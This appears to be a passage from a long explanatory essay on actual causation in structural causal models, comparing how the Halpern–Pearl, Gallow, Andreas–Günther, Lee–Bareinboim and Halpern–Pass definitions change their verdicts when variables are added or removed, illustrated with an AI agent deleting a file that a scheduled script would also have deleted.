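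Making the schedule an endogenous variable, S, separates a morning when the scheduled script fails from a morning with no script scheduled. Treating a script failure as abnormal excludes only the first, and the second remains available under the updated version. To guarantee the original verdict under that version, the company would also have to claim that a morning with no script scheduled is less normal than what happened.

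The assumptions have an even stronger effect under the modified version. A single event that is a cause stays one, because CE keeps its witness world as normal as before. If the added variables also respect their equations, a single event that is not a cause does not become one, by the same argument as in the theorem. Adding variables would then never change the verdict on a single event.

### Fault trees

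Engineers' fault trees give a clearer picture of when added variables matter. In the canal lock that Caltais and colleagues studied, a variable for whether the alert fails kept the viewers' lapse from being a cause under the original version. To see why, let E be 1 if the power is out, V if the online viewers miss the fish, O if the operator fails to act and L if the lock fails to open. Without the extra variable,

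L = E or (V and O)

In the actual case, E = 1, V = 1 and O = 0. If we imagine that the power is on and the operator isn't paying attention, the lock fails only if the viewers miss the fish, so V = 1 is a cause.

We can now add a variable F for "the alert fails", with F = (V and O) and L = (E or F). The alert did not actually fail, so F is 0. AC2(b) lets us return F to 0 in the imagined case. The lock then opens even though the viewers missed the fish, so V = 1 is no longer a cause.

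The equations have the same form as those for the prisoner and the loaded gun, where adding a variable for "the second man fires a loaded gun" has the same effect. Adding variables can always make the original version agree with the updated one for single events, but Halpern warns that there may be no natural choice of variables. His general method may need a separate variable for each witness.

Caltais and colleagues also consider a tree with the same logic but different gates, which we can write as:

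G1 = E or V

G2 = E or O

L = G1 and G2

G1 and G2 are both actually 1, and V = 1 is again a cause under the original version. If the power is on and we hold G2 at 1, L follows V, and returning G1 to its actual value can't prevent the failure. So two conservative extensions of the same small model give opposite verdicts. Under the updated version, V = 1 is not a cause in any of the three models, though this version can also give different results for some other pairs of equivalent trees.

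The paper's general rule for the original version is that one failure causes the system's failure if an unbroken chain of failed events connects the two. The exception is a chain on which an "and" gate and an "or" gate share an input, but only 10 of 54 real fault trees in a benchmark contain such chains. The paper defends the dependence on gates because a gate represents a real event that could happen for a reason the engineers overlooked.

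Under the modified version, the choice of gates doesn't affect the verdict. A set of basic failures is a cause if the other failures that occurred would not have brought the system down on their own, and no smaller set meets this condition. In the example, the power failure is the only cause.

This works because fault trees of this kind contain no "not" gates, so undoing a basic failure never makes a working gate fail. Holding a gate at its actual value could only keep it from starting to work, which never helps save the system. There is therefore no reason to hold anything fixed, or to add variables for that purpose.

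The equation for R contains a "not", as would the equation for any backup, retry or alarm that starts because the agent didn't act. But an investigator can't rule out such a process by looking at a small model's equations. For example, the file model with A, S and D has the equation D = A or S, a fault tree with a single gate. Nothing in that equation shows that a variable with a "not" is missing.

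### Does the pattern of paths have to change?

Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that adding variables doesn't change a verdict unless it changes the pattern of paths between variables. For example, we could insert a small brush fire as a variable between the lightning and the forest fire. There would still be two paths to the forest fire, one from the lightning and one from the match. But adding variables for Suzy's hit and Billy's hit to their story creates a third path, which runs from Suzy's throw to her hit, to Billy's failure to hit an intact bottle, and then to the shattering. Halpern and Hitchcock offered this idea as an intuition and left the exact conditions for later research.

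The file incident fits the conjecture because adding R creates a new path from the agent's deletion through the script to the outcome. The assassin example also fits, because adding Y1 creates a new path from X1 to B.

The canal lock is a problem for the conjecture under the original version of the definition. After we add F, there are still three paths to the lock's failure, but two of them meet one step earlier. If "pattern" means the number of paths, the verdict changed without a change in the pattern. Halpern and Hitchcock used the updated version, whose verdict doesn't change in this case, so this is not a counterexample to the conjecture as they made it.

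A new path is a reason to check the verdict again, but the verdict may not change. With G1 and G2, the power failure has two paths to the lock instead of one, yet the cause is still the same under the modified version.

### When to stop adding variables

Halpern and Hitchcock's test imagines a single series of models, but a small model can grow in different directions. Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, told here with agents instead of power sources. Two agents each send a command to delete a file, and a switch determines whose command goes through. Let P and Q be 1 if the first and second agents send the command, T be 1 if the switch is set to the second agent, and G be 1 if the file is gone:

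G = (P and not T) or (Q and T)

All four variables are 1. The updated version counts the first agent's command as a cause, because we can imagine the switch in its other position. If we add variables for whether each agent's command reaches the file, the first agent's command no longer counts as a cause, which seems right.

But the same equation also describes a system in which the second agent's command acts as the switch. If Q is 1, the system deletes the file when either P or T is 1. If Q is 0, it deletes the file only when P is 1 and T is 0. If a variable is added for each mechanism, the first agent's command is still a cause. The two systems delete the file under the same conditions, so an investigator has to inspect their internal mechanisms to find out which variables to add.

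A workable rule for an investigator might look like this:

1. Add only variables for events that somebody could intervene on, and check that each addition is conservative. If experiments on the old variables give new results, the old model was wrong and needs correcting first.
2. Start with anything that the agent's action prevented or triggered and that could affect the outcome by another path, such as backups and retries.
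3. Under the modified version, stop if a single event turns out to be a cause, because further conservative additions can't change that. Under the original and updated versions, first add variables for which process did the damage.
4. If the event is not a cause, stop when nobody involved can name another variable that passes the experiments for partial mediation. List the variables that failed them.
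5. If the verdict rests on treating some world as abnormal, name that world and say who decided that it was abnormal.

This rule gives a reason to stop adding variables, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict will hold. Halpern and Hitchcock's test requires the verdict to stay the same in every later model, and an investigator can check only a few. After Y1, we could add a hundred variables unrelated to the coffee without changing the verdict, and then adding X2 would reverse it under the original and updated versions. Surviving many additions is therefore weak evidence for a verdict unless they included the variables most likely to overturn it. In a dispute, each side can help by naming those variables for the other, since a company's engineers know about backups that an outsider would miss, and an outsider has less reason to leave variables out.

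## Using definitions whose verdicts survive a change of variables

Halpern showed that adding variables can reverse a verdict repeatedly. The problem may be the definition of causation rather than the choice of variables. A better definition might give the same verdict in every reasonable model, so investigators would no longer need to look for variables that overturn it. Several recently proposed definitions are more stable than the Halpern–Pearl definition under some changes of variables, but none is stable under all of them.

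### Variables that should make no difference

In *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow set out to build a definition of causation that gives the same verdict on whether C caused E in any two correct models containing both. He published the theory in 2021 as *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation*.

To make the requirement precise, he describes two kinds of "inessential" variable, which we can remove from a correct model without making it incorrect. A variable's parents are the variables in its equation, and its children are the variables whose equations include it.

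- **An exogenous variable.** We replace it with its actual value wherever it appears. It is inessential if every remaining equation can still produce every value of its own variable.
- **A link in a chain.** This is an endogenous variable with one parent and at most one child, where the parent does not also appear in the child's equation. We remove it by substituting its equation into the child's. It is inessential if the remaining equations pass the same test.

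For example, a model of a match being struck can leave out oxygen as long as oxygen is present. If there were no oxygen, substituting its absence into the equation would mean the match never lights, and striking it would wrongly appear irrelevant to lighting it.

Gallow calls a theory model-invariant if removing inessential variables never changes its verdicts. He argues that the Halpern–Pearl definition and its main rivals all fail this test.

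### A case where the Halpern–Pearl verdict changes

Suppose the scheduler cancels the 09:05 script as soon as the agent sends a delete command. Let A be 1 if the agent sends the command and K be 1 if the command removes the file:

K = A

R = S and not A

D = K or R

The agent sends the command and the script was on the schedule, so K = 1, R = 0 and D = 1. If we hold R at 0 and change A to 0, the file survives. A = 1 is therefore a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

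S is inessential, and replacing it with 1 gives R = not A. R now has one parent, A, and one child, D, and A is not a parent of D. So R is inessential too, and removing it leaves:

K = A

D = K or not A

In this model, D is 1 whenever A is 0, whatever we do to K. A = 1 is no longer a cause under any version.

Gallow's theory gives the same verdict in both models because it tests one link at a time. For the link from K to D, it uses only D's equation, keeps D's other parents at their actual values and changes K. In the small model, A stays at 1, so changing K to 0 makes D = 0. The link from A to K also passes, so an unbroken chain runs from the command to the missing file. The Halpern–Pearl test can't test the links separately, because it has to keep A at 0 throughout.

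Testing links separately would, on its own, count too many causes. With S replaced by 1, the equations above also describe the hiker who jumps away from a boulder, where A is the boulder's fall, K is the jump and R is the spot's staying clear. An unbroken chain runs from the fall to the hiker's survival, so the test would count the fall as a cause of the survival. Gallow therefore labels each value of a variable as either default, the state a thing stays in unless something acts on it, or deviant. A chain must start and end with deviant values, so it can end at a missing file, which is deviant, but not at the hiker's survival, which is default.

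| Event and outcome | Halpern–Pearl, with the extra variable | Halpern–Pearl, without it | Gallow, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's command; the file is gone | cause | not a cause | cause |
| The boulder's fall; the hiker survives | cause | not a cause | not a cause |

Halpern's normality ordering doesn't give the same protection against a change of variables. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther add a variable for a second boulder, which in fact stays where it is. The model now allows a scenario in which only the second boulder falls and the hiker fails to jump. This scenario breaks no equation and seems about as normal as what happened. The first boulder's fall therefore becomes a cause of survival under the updated version with normality, and part of a cause under the modified one. Gallow's verdict stays the same,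 because survival is still a default state.

### How Gallow weakens production

Gallow starts from an intuitive idea he calls production. C produces E if a chain of variables leads from C to E, every variable has a deviant value, and each value depends on the one before it. People rarely dispute that such a C is a cause.

However, production is not model-invariant. Suppose an agent switches off a monitor that would have blocked an upload, and the upload goes through. The chain runs from switching off the monitor, through the monitor's failure to block, to the upload. Failing to block is a default state, so in this model the agent did not produce the upload. But the variable for whether the monitor blocks is an inessential link. If we remove it, the chain goes directly from one deviant event to another, and the agent did produce the upload.

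Gallow therefore weakens production just enough to make the two verdicts agree. In the 2018 version, C is a cause of E if a path between them meets three conditions:

1. Each value on the path depends on the one before it. If both values are deviant and their alternatives are default, the test for a single link is enough. Otherwise, changing the earlier variable must change the later one when all the equations operate.
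2. The first and last values are deviant and their alternatives are default.
3. If a variable on the path would also affect a later one by a route off the path, both have deviant values with default alternatives.

The alternatives must also match from one link in a causal chain to the next. Suppose a dog bites a man's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The bite explains only why he used his left hand rather than his right. The taxi stopped because he hailed it rather than not hailing it, so the bite did not cause it to stop.

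When several events are each enough for an outcome, Gallow lets the path start from all of them together and treats them as joint causes. He leaves open whether every but-for cause counts as a cause, even when no such path exists. The theory is model-invariant either way, so invariance can't settle that question.

### What the theory takes as given

Gallow's guarantee covers only correct models, and it does not cover R, the variable that mattered most in the original file incident, where R = S and not A, and D = A or R. If we replace S with 1, R's only parent is A, but A also appears in the equation for D, so R is not an inessential link. Gallow would call the smaller model, with D = A or S, incorrect because it implies that the agent and the script affect the file by separate routes. But an investigator who has only the smaller model needs to know about R to see that it is incorrect.

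The theory also needs labels for which values are default, and Gallow concedes that a theory like this is incomplete without an independent account of them. He assumes only that a neuron's default state is not firing. Labels for an AI agent are easier to dispute. If a company persuades an investigator that deleting files is the agent's default behaviour, the deletion can't start a path, so it isn't a cause of the file's absence. Counting but-for causes as well doesn't help, because the script would have deleted the file anyway.

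### When two models agree about causation

Gallow's rules specify when we may remove a variable, but they don't define when two models agree. *Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers 2021) proposes such a definition for models that share some variables. It ignores how many steps or paths connect two variables, since we can always add another step, and requires two kinds of agreement.

Some values are directly sufficient for others if fixing the first guarantees the second, whatever the context and the values of the other variables. They are sufficient if a chain of directly sufficient steps connects them. Two models are **functionally equivalent** if, among the variables they share, the same values are sufficient for the same others in both models.

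**Structural equivalence** requires the models to agree on which changes in the shared variables can lead, step by step, to which other changes. They must agree both in general and when the other variables keep their actual values in a given context.

Beckers calls two models causally equivalent if they meet both conditions. This is stricter than requiring one to be a conservative extension of the other, as the file incident shows. The model with A, S, R and D is a conservative extension of the one with D = A or S, since both predict the same D under every intervention on A and S. But S = 1 guarantees that the file is gone only in the smaller model. In the larger one, the file survives even with S = 1 if we set both A and R to 0. For Beckers, then, the two models are not equivalent, and we have no reason to expect a definition of causation to give the same verdict in both.

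Beckers proposes that a good definition of actual causation should give the same verdict in equivalent models. The two models with K are equivalent in this sense once S is fixed at 1, because Gallow's rules for removing variables always preserve equivalence. The Halpern–Pearl definition gives different verdicts in these two models, so it fails the test. However, the test doesn't show which of two inequivalent models to use.

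### Objections to Gallow's theory

Andreas and Günther call Gallow's theory perhaps the most elaborate one based on causal models, but they object to several of its results.

Some objections to Gallow's theory concern switches. In one example, Paula normally drives through a tunnel, but it is closed, so she takes a mountain pass instead. The closure is deviant, and the theory implies that it causes her to cross the mountains, even though she would have crossed them through the tunnel anyway. We could avoid this by not treating the closure as deviant, but then the theory would also imply that it doesn't cause her to take the pass.

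An AI agent can create the same problem. Suppose an agent takes server 1 offline (T = 1), so that a job runs on server 2 instead:

V1 = not T

V2 = T

J = V1 or V2

T stands for taking server 1 offline, V1 and V2 for servers 1 and 2 running the job, and J for the job being finished. If 1 is the deviant value of every variable, T = 1 causes J = 1 through V2. We can then add a variable G for whether the scheduler sends the job to server 1, so that G = not T, V1 = G and V2 = not G. G is 0, its default value, and it affects J through both V1 and V2. The path through G fails Gallow's third condition, so taking server 1 offline no longer counts as a cause of the job being finished.

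G has two children, so it isn't an inessential link and the change doesn't violate Gallow's guarantee. But the models with and without G are causally equivalent in Beckers's sense. The verdicts of Gallow's theory stay the same when we remove links from a chain, but not always when we add a variable where two paths divide.

Andreas and Günther also object that Gallow's theory rules out causation by simple prevention. If an agent blocks an attack, the attack's failure is a default state, so the theory implies that the agent didn't cause it. Gallow can reply by also counting but-for causes, or by dropping the requirement that effects be deviant. Andreas and Günther answer that causes would then no longer transmit deviance to their effects, which was the theory's main motivation. They suggest making defaults depend on what we would otherwise expect, so that once an attack is under way, its failure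 could count as deviant. Gallow is sympathetic to such refinements but doesn't develop them.

They also point to a conflict in Gallow's treatment of outcomes with several sufficient causes. He is inclined to say that such causes act only jointly, but under his 2021 definition, each member of a joint cause counts as a cause without qualification.

*How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow 2023) offers a later theory on which including more variables never makes us retract a claim that one thing caused another, though it may reveal new causes.

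### Leaving the cause and the effect open

The basic idea in *Difference-Making Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2021) is to start with full information about how events depend on one another but leave open whether the supposed cause and its effect happened. If adding the supposed cause then makes the effect follow, it was a cause. This easily handles a fire with two sufficient causes, such as lightning and a match. If we leave open whether there was lightning, a match or a fire, and then add the lightning, the fire follows.

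In the current version, we keep as many of the other facts as we can without settling whether the cause and effect occurred. In the original file incident, we can keep the fact that the script deleted nothing, but we have to drop the fact that it was on the schedule, because that alone would imply that the file is gone. If we then add the agent's deletion, it follows that the file is gone.

One more condition is that any dropped fact that neither affects the cause nor depends on it must be deviant. The script's place on the schedule is such a fact, and for a routine script it looks normal. If it is normal, the agent's deletion is not a cause.

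Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, objects to this kind of result. He counts seven definitions in seven papers by Andreas and Günther and argues that the pair face a dilemma. Some of their earlier definitions separate preemption from switches by structure alone, and by that standard the later ones are wrong about several kinds of switch. The three most recent rely on deviance instead, so they are wrong about preemption whenever the backup process is normal. Relying on deviance also weakens the pair's complaint that rival theories can't separate the two cases by structure.

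Beckers also disputes Andreas and Günther's claim to have found an alternative to counterfactual theories. He proves that their latest definition is equivalent to two others. The first, which they classify as a regularity theory, says that a cause belongs to a minimal set of conditions sufficient for its effect. The second defines causation by what would have happened without the cause. Beckers grants that two definitions can agree on every case and still explain causation differently. But Andreas and Günther support their approach mainly by its verdicts on examples, which support any equivalent definition equally well.

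### Combining dependence with production

The computer scientists Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to separate preemption from switches without using defaults. Their definition has three conditions for X = x to be a cause of an outcome:

- **Dependence.** Changing X, perhaps along with some other variables, changes the outcome, and no smaller set of changes would do so. The other variables must be ones that changing X alone would leave as they were.
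- **Production.** A path leads from X to the outcome, and every variable between them changes too and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- **Asymmetry.** The alternative value of X would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

In the server example, changing T changes V1 and V2, so we can't set either of them separately. The job finishes whatever T is, so taking server 1 offline is not a cause. In the four-variable file model, changing A doesn't change S, so we may set both to 0. The file then survives, so the agent's deletion is a cause. The script's place on the schedule is not a cause, because its only path runs through R, which would be 0 either way.

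Lee and Bareinboim accept that the choice of variables still matters under their definition. They argue that some models of preemption and of switches share the same equations, as the models of the file incident and the hiker do, so the modeller has to add intermediate variables or give the outcome more values to tell the two apart.

They illustrate the second option with two clients who write to the same file server, first Alice and then Bob. If the server keeps only the first write, Alice is the only cause of its final contents. If it keeps only the last write, Bob is the only cause. If it merges the two writes, both clients are causes. If the outcome is only whether the server holds any data, both are causes in all three cases. For two AI agents that write to a shared file, an investigator would therefore have to decide whether to ask what caused the file to exist or what caused its contents.

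### Four changes of variables compared

For each of four changes, the table gives each definition's verdict before the change and then its verdict after. The value 1 counts as deviant throughout, including for the variable that records whether the script is on the schedule.

| Change | Event judged | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Gallow | Andreas and Günther | Lee and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
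| Treat S as a fixed fact in the four-variable file model | the agent's deletion | cause; cause | cause; cause | cause; not | cause; not |
| Remove R from the model with K, with S fixed | the agent's command | cause; not | cause; cause | not; not | not; not |
| Add G to the server model | taking server 1 offline | cause; cause | cause; not | not; not | not; not |
| Add R to D = A or S | the script's being scheduled | part of a cause; not | part of a cause; not | cause; not | cause; not |

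The first change leaves R = not A and D = A or R. These equations guarantee that the file is gone, so Andreas and Günther's method cannot leave the outcome open. On Lee and Bareinboim's definition, the agent's deletion becomes a switch between two ways of losing the file. An investigator who uses either definition should therefore keep the backup's readiness as a variable.

A stable verdict can also be wrong. Under the last two definitions, the agent's command doesn't count as a cause of the loss either before or after the second change.

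None of the four definitions gives the same verdict before and after the last change of variables, though Gallow and Beckers have a principled reason not to expect the verdict to stay the same.

### Replacing variables with a language

With Halpern and Pass's definition, we can hold fixed the true statements of a language instead of the variables of a causal model. The definition needs only an account of what would have been true if things had been different, so it can cover causes that the Halpern–Pearl definition can't express, such as an agent holding a certain belief or one of two events having happened.

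Halpern and Pass prove that the definition agrees with the modified version in any causal model if we may hold fixed only statements that certain variables have certain values, joined by "and". A change of variables then affects both definitions in the same way.

Allowing statements with "or" can change the verdict even if the variables stay the same. In the file incident, the statement "the agent didn't delete the file or the script didn't" is true because the script didn't. Now suppose the script had not been on the schedule and the statement had still been true. Halpern and Pass's rule for causal models lets us make the statement true in any consistent way, including one in which neither program deletes the file. The file then survives, so the script's place on the schedule becomes a cause of the loss. Halpern and Pass give the same example with rocks, where Billy's throw becomes a cause.

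If statements can be joined with "or" without limit, everything true becomes a cause. For example, suppose the office lights are on and a file is missing. The statement "the office lights are on or the file still exists" is then true because the lights are on. If the lights had been off and the statement had still been true, the file would exist, so the lights would count as a cause of the file being missing. Halpern and Pass avoid this by allowing only a few statements of this kind, so someone has to choose the statements, much as a modeller chooses variables.

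The new definition can make a verdict depend less on which alternatives to an action are listed. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, running away is a cause, because he could have entered the right code instead. Under the new definition, if the language has no "or", the verdict depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. Running away is a cause if he knew the code, but not if he would have entered a wrong one. Halpern and Pass think the new definition arguably gives the better answer for a 100-digit code, but the Halpern–Pearl definition is arguably right if the code has only one digit.

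## Deciding whether a verdict is about the world or about the model

Even with the newer definitions, two careful people can disagree. Suppose an outside investigator uses the four-variable file model and finds that the agent's deletion caused the loss. The company uses the model without R, the variable for whether the script deletes the file, and finds under the modified version that the deletion was not a cause on its own. Both models correctly predict whether the file is gone for every combination of A and S. Is one of the findings false, or are they answers to different questions?

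Some disagreements between models are about facts, such as whether the script still had permission to delete files. For these, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest assigning each model a probability of being right, and using those probabilities to work out how likely it is that one event caused another. This method doesn't help here, because nobody disputes what happened or what either program would have done.

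Published answers differ in how much they leave to the person who builds the model. A common objection to leaving anything to that person is that responsibility needs one answer, since somebody either pays for the lost file or doesn't. Halpern and Pearl reply that people already argue in court about which description of an event is better.

### A cause relative to a model

On Halpern and Pearl's view, the claim "the agent's deletion caused the loss" is incomplete until we name a model and a context, so the investigator and the company can both be right.

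Halpern and Hitchcock add that the choice of variables is partly subjective, though the equations are not, and that this makes judgments about actual causes partly subjective too. They contrast this with the prevailing view in philosophy, that analysing causation is like a chemist analysing the structure of a molecule.

Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. They find each answer reasonable, and the right choice of variables can produce any of them. The four answers don't conflict, since one model could include all four causes. In the file incident, by contrast, the same event is a cause in one model but not in the other.

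Halpern and Hitchcock think the choice of model needs justification. For example, a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident has to be able to justify the model, and the opposing lawyer needs to know which objections to it are legitimate. The outside investigator can legitimately object that the company's model can't represent a crash of the scheduled script, while the company has no comparable objection to the larger model.

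So a verdict can be relative to a model and still be open to criticism. This answers the objection about responsibility as long as one side has the better model. If two models are equally defensible, a court can still choose between them, but on this view it has no further fact about causation to discover.

### A cause in some apt model, or in every one

Philosophers who analyse causation with these models usually want to say that one event caused another without adding "in this model", so they make a claim about all the apt models at once. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, explains that this is why using variables doesn't by itself make causation relative. If c caused e whenever some apt model makes it a cause, then finding such a model shows that c caused e, and not just relative to that model. Similarly, a number is composite if some smaller number other than 1 divides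 it, and we don't call it composite relative to that divisor.

The usual rule requires the event to be a cause in at least one apt model. McDonald describes *Structural equations and causation* (Hall 2007) as a notable exception that requires the event to be a cause in every apt model. The table applies both rules to the file incident, assuming that the models with and without R are the only apt ones.

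| Event | Version of the definition | Model without R | Model with R | At least one apt model | Every apt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's deletion | updated | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| the script's being scheduled | updated | cause | not | cause | not |
| the agent's deletion | modified | not on its own | cause | cause | not |
| the script's being scheduled | modified | not on its own | not | not | not |

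Most people would say that the deletion caused the loss and the schedule didn't. The updated definition gives that result if a cause must count as one in every apt model, and the modified definition gives it if a cause need only count as one in a single apt model. The first combination fails if the model with only A and D is also apt. The second, oddly, also counts the deletion and the schedule together as a cause, because that pair is a cause in the model without R, even though the deletion is enough by itself in the other model. The definition's minimality condition applies only within a single model, so it doesn't rule out the pair.

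McDonald calls the choice between "at least one" and "every" conventional, because a theory of aptness can be adjusted to fit either. But until somebody has a complete theory of aptness, the choice affects who has the easier case. If one apt model is enough, the outside investigator has to find only one in which the deletion is a cause, while the company has to claim that it isn't a cause in any apt model, including those nobody has built. If every apt model has to agree, the company has the easier case.

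Choosing variables also risks circularity. McDonald (2022), in *Actual Causation*, observes that work on definitions has relied largely on models that seem natural, and that these may seem natural because they capture what we already believe about the causes. Including R therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the expected verdict, such as an experiment showing that the agent's deletion stops the script.

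Both rules are meant to give the single answer that responsibility seems to need, and they give the two sides in court something definite to argue about. But they produce a single answer only if we can say which models are apt, and McDonald thinks we can't do this without deciding what could have happened.

### A cause relative to what could have happened

McDonald's main example is a pigeon called Alice, who pecks at scarlet things and nothing else. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks it. Let X be 1 if the chip is red and Y be 1 if Alice pecks, with the equation Y = X. The model implies two things:

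- If the chip were not red, Alice would not peck. This is true, because everything scarlet is red.
- If the chip were red, Alice would peck. This is true if we hold fixed what the factory makes, because any red chip in the yard is then scarlet. It is false if the chip could have been any colour, because it might then have been another shade of red.

Whether the model is accurate depends on what each variable stands for and on what else could have happened. These possibilities make up a modal profile, which we can describe as a set of possible worlds or by listing the facts we hold fixed. The same situation has many profiles, because we can hold different facts fixed.

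This is a problem for anyone who holds that one apt model is enough to make a causal claim true. If the profile with the factory's two colours is allowed, then the chip's being red caused Alice to peck, without qualification. McDonald finds this misleading at best, because it was the chip's being scarlet that mattered.

In her other main example, adapted from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant. He eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15. The palace puts out biscuits only then, in a tearoom at least twenty minutes away, so he can't do both. If we hold the lock and the palace layout fixed, we can use one variable with the values "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant", which makes his eating biscuits a cause of the wilting. If the biscuits also give him a stomach ache, a similar model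 makes his failure to water the plant a cause of the stomach ache.

Both results sound wrong, because in an obvious sense he could have eaten the biscuits and watered the plant. The lock and the layout still allow him to do neither, so to get the result about the stomach ache we also have to hold fixed that he does one or the other, an assumption McDonald doesn't state.

An AI agent could easily be in the prince's position. Suppose it can run only one job in the hour before a disk fails, and it runs a sales report instead of a backup. If we hold the one-job limit fixed, running the report caused the data loss. If the agent could have run both jobs, only its failure to run the backup caused the loss.

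McDonald proposes making the modal profile part of every causal claim. The prince's eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt given the lock and the layout, but not given that he could have done both. On this view, which she calls causal relativism, a claim that doesn't indicate a profile is underspecified. *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* extends the argument to any theory that reduces actual causation to counterfactual dependence or general causal dependence, whether or not the theory uses causal models. Replacing the variables with a language, as Halpern and Pass do, would therefore not avoid the problem.

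### Why not include every possibility?

McDonald gives two reasons to doubt that the relativity would disappear if a single model covered everything that could have happened.

One comes from an example by Hausman, Stern and Weinberger, in which a cylinder of gas has a piston that someone can lock in place. While the piston is locked, its position determines the volume of the gas, and the volume and temperature determine the pressure. Once the piston is free to move, the weight on top determines the pressure, the pressure and temperature determine the volume, and the volume determines the piston's position. Unlocking the piston therefore changes the equations as well as the values of the variables, and McDonald concludes that no single structural causal model can represent both arrangements. An agent with an approval mode may be similar. When the mode is on, a person's decision determines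 what the agent does, but when it is off, what the agent does may determine what the person decides.

The other reason is that a model of everything possible would have far too many causes. McDonald imagines a car parked in a suburb of Seattle in 1932. Physically, the car could instead have gone through a wormhole to Wuhan and killed the first COVID-19 patient before the virus spread. If we count that possibility, the fact that the car was parked was a direct cause of the pandemic.

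McDonald argues that counting only serious possibilities doesn't restore a single answer, because there is no one measure of what is likely or normal, and a measure that matched our causal judgments would make causation depend on us.

She therefore distinguishes whether causation is objective from whether it is real, which people often confuse. In her sense, causation is objective if questions about it have one determinate answer, and real if the answers don't depend on anyone's mind or language. Causal relativism holds that causation is real but not objective. We choose which profile to consider, but once we have chosen, it isn't up to us what caused what.

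Some profiles are still more useful than others. McDonald suggests that people prefer causal claims that hold in many everyday situations without anyone having to track peculiar facts. For example, "not watering the plant caused it to wilt" is useful in most homes, but "eating biscuits caused it to wilt" is useful only in that palace.

Under relativism, people deciding who is responsible argue about which facts to hold fixed rather than about models. That is an improvement, because each side can name those facts and ask who controlled them. A customer who had no say in the limit of one job can reasonably treat it as unchangeable, but if the company set the limit, it shouldn't be able to do the same when we ask what the company caused.

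A profile doesn't settle every dispute, though. Suppose the company holds fixed that the script is on the schedule and works, so exactly one of the two programs will delete the file. The company could argue that the two deletions are alternatives, like the prince's two options, and belong in one variable. The file is gone whatever value that variable has, so the agent's deletion would not be a cause. The investigator would reply that the deletions are separate events and that one prevents the other. To decide who is right, we need to know when two events are distinct, and McDonald leaves open how to make that precise. We can't say that events are distinct only if the profile allows every combination of them, because if we hold enough facts fixed, a cause and its effect always occur together even though they are distinct.

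### A cause whatever the model

Gallow's theory aims to ensure that removing an inessential variable never changes a verdict. This aim fits the realist idea that what caused what doesn't depend on which details somebody chose to include in a model. It also requires some models to be correct and others incorrect. For example, a model in which the state of an umbrella determines whether it rains is incorrect.

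This is the most direct answer to the objection about responsibility. Gallow would call the company's model incorrect, so the company's finding would not count, however well the model predicts whether the file is gone. But an investigator who follows Gallow has to defend both the claim that a model is correct and the labels for default and deviant states. McDonald notes that in earlier work Gallow made a related notion relative to a region of possibilities. A theory can therefore give the same verdict when we remove a variable and still depend on what we think could have happened.

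Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, offers an account of what makes causal structure objective. Suppose that weight (W) and anxiety (N) both raise blood pressure (H), and that w, n and h stand for everything else that affects each of them:

W = w

N = n

H = aW + bN + h

We can rearrange these equations so that blood pressure comes first:

H = h*, where h* = aw + bn + h

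W = H/a + w*, where w* = −(bn + h)/a

The rearranged equations are equally true, but they seem to make weight depend on blood pressure. In the original equations, the leftover terms w, n and h vary independently. After the rearrangement, h* and w* both contain n and h, so they vary together. Papineau holds that the causal order is the one that leaves these terms independent, and that their independence is a fact about the world, not about our interests.

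The same test can justify including a variable. If we leave out the policy P that the ten copies of an agent share, the leftover terms for the copies vary together, so we need P whatever our purpose is.

But the test doesn't tell us to include R. Papineau's account requires a model to include common causes, not every intermediate step, and R is an intermediate step between the agent's deletion and the loss. If A and S vary independently, the models with and without R both pass. Papineau accepts that single events require more than this test. When we choose a model for a single event, we commit to treating everything outside it as fixed background, and this can change what counts as an actual cause. He says it is a matter of debate whether anything beyond practical considerations decides that choice. So his account supports objective causal laws, but not the claim that every incident has only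 one correct verdict.

### Objective effects, practical verdicts

Halpern and Hitchcock point out that judgments about actual causes can be partly subjective without making all of causation subjective, because actual causation is only one part of it. There is an objective fact about what would happen under each intervention, but our purposes, including what we regard as normal, can affect which events we single out as actual causes.

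In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hitchcock (2009) defends this kind of approach against Hall, who argues that structural equations fail without a distinction between default states and departures from them. Hitchcock also presents counterexamples to Hall's own theory. McDonald lists papers by both among those that allow actual causation to depend on us.

Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people's moral beliefs affected their judgments about causes. They say people can differ in this way even when they agree on the equations. The experiments show how people use the word "cause", but they don't show that actual causation depends on moral beliefs. McDonald explains the same evidence by saying that norms affect which modal profile people prefer.

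In practice, the company and the outside investigator can agree on a great deal before they argue about the word "cause." Both can accept that the script would have removed the file if the agent hadn't deleted it, and that the file would have survived if the script had failed and the agent had left it alone. An engineer who wants to prevent future losses needs to fix both programs, whichever one we call the cause.

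A court needs more than that, and its purpose may determine which events it should single out. But if we call the deletion a cause partly because the agent shouldn't have done it, we can't then use the causal finding as separate evidence that someone is to blame, because that would count the same judgment twice. Anyone who takes this approach should state the norm openly and keep it apart from the experimental results.

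### Wording a finding about an agent

The table gives a wording of the outside investigator's finding for each view, and what a critic would have to show to refute it.

| View | Wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| relative to a model | "In the model with A, S, R and D, under the modified version, the agent's deletion caused the loss." | an error in the equations or the calculation |
| at least one apt model | "The agent's deletion caused the loss, because it is a cause in this apt model." | a reason why the model isn't apt |
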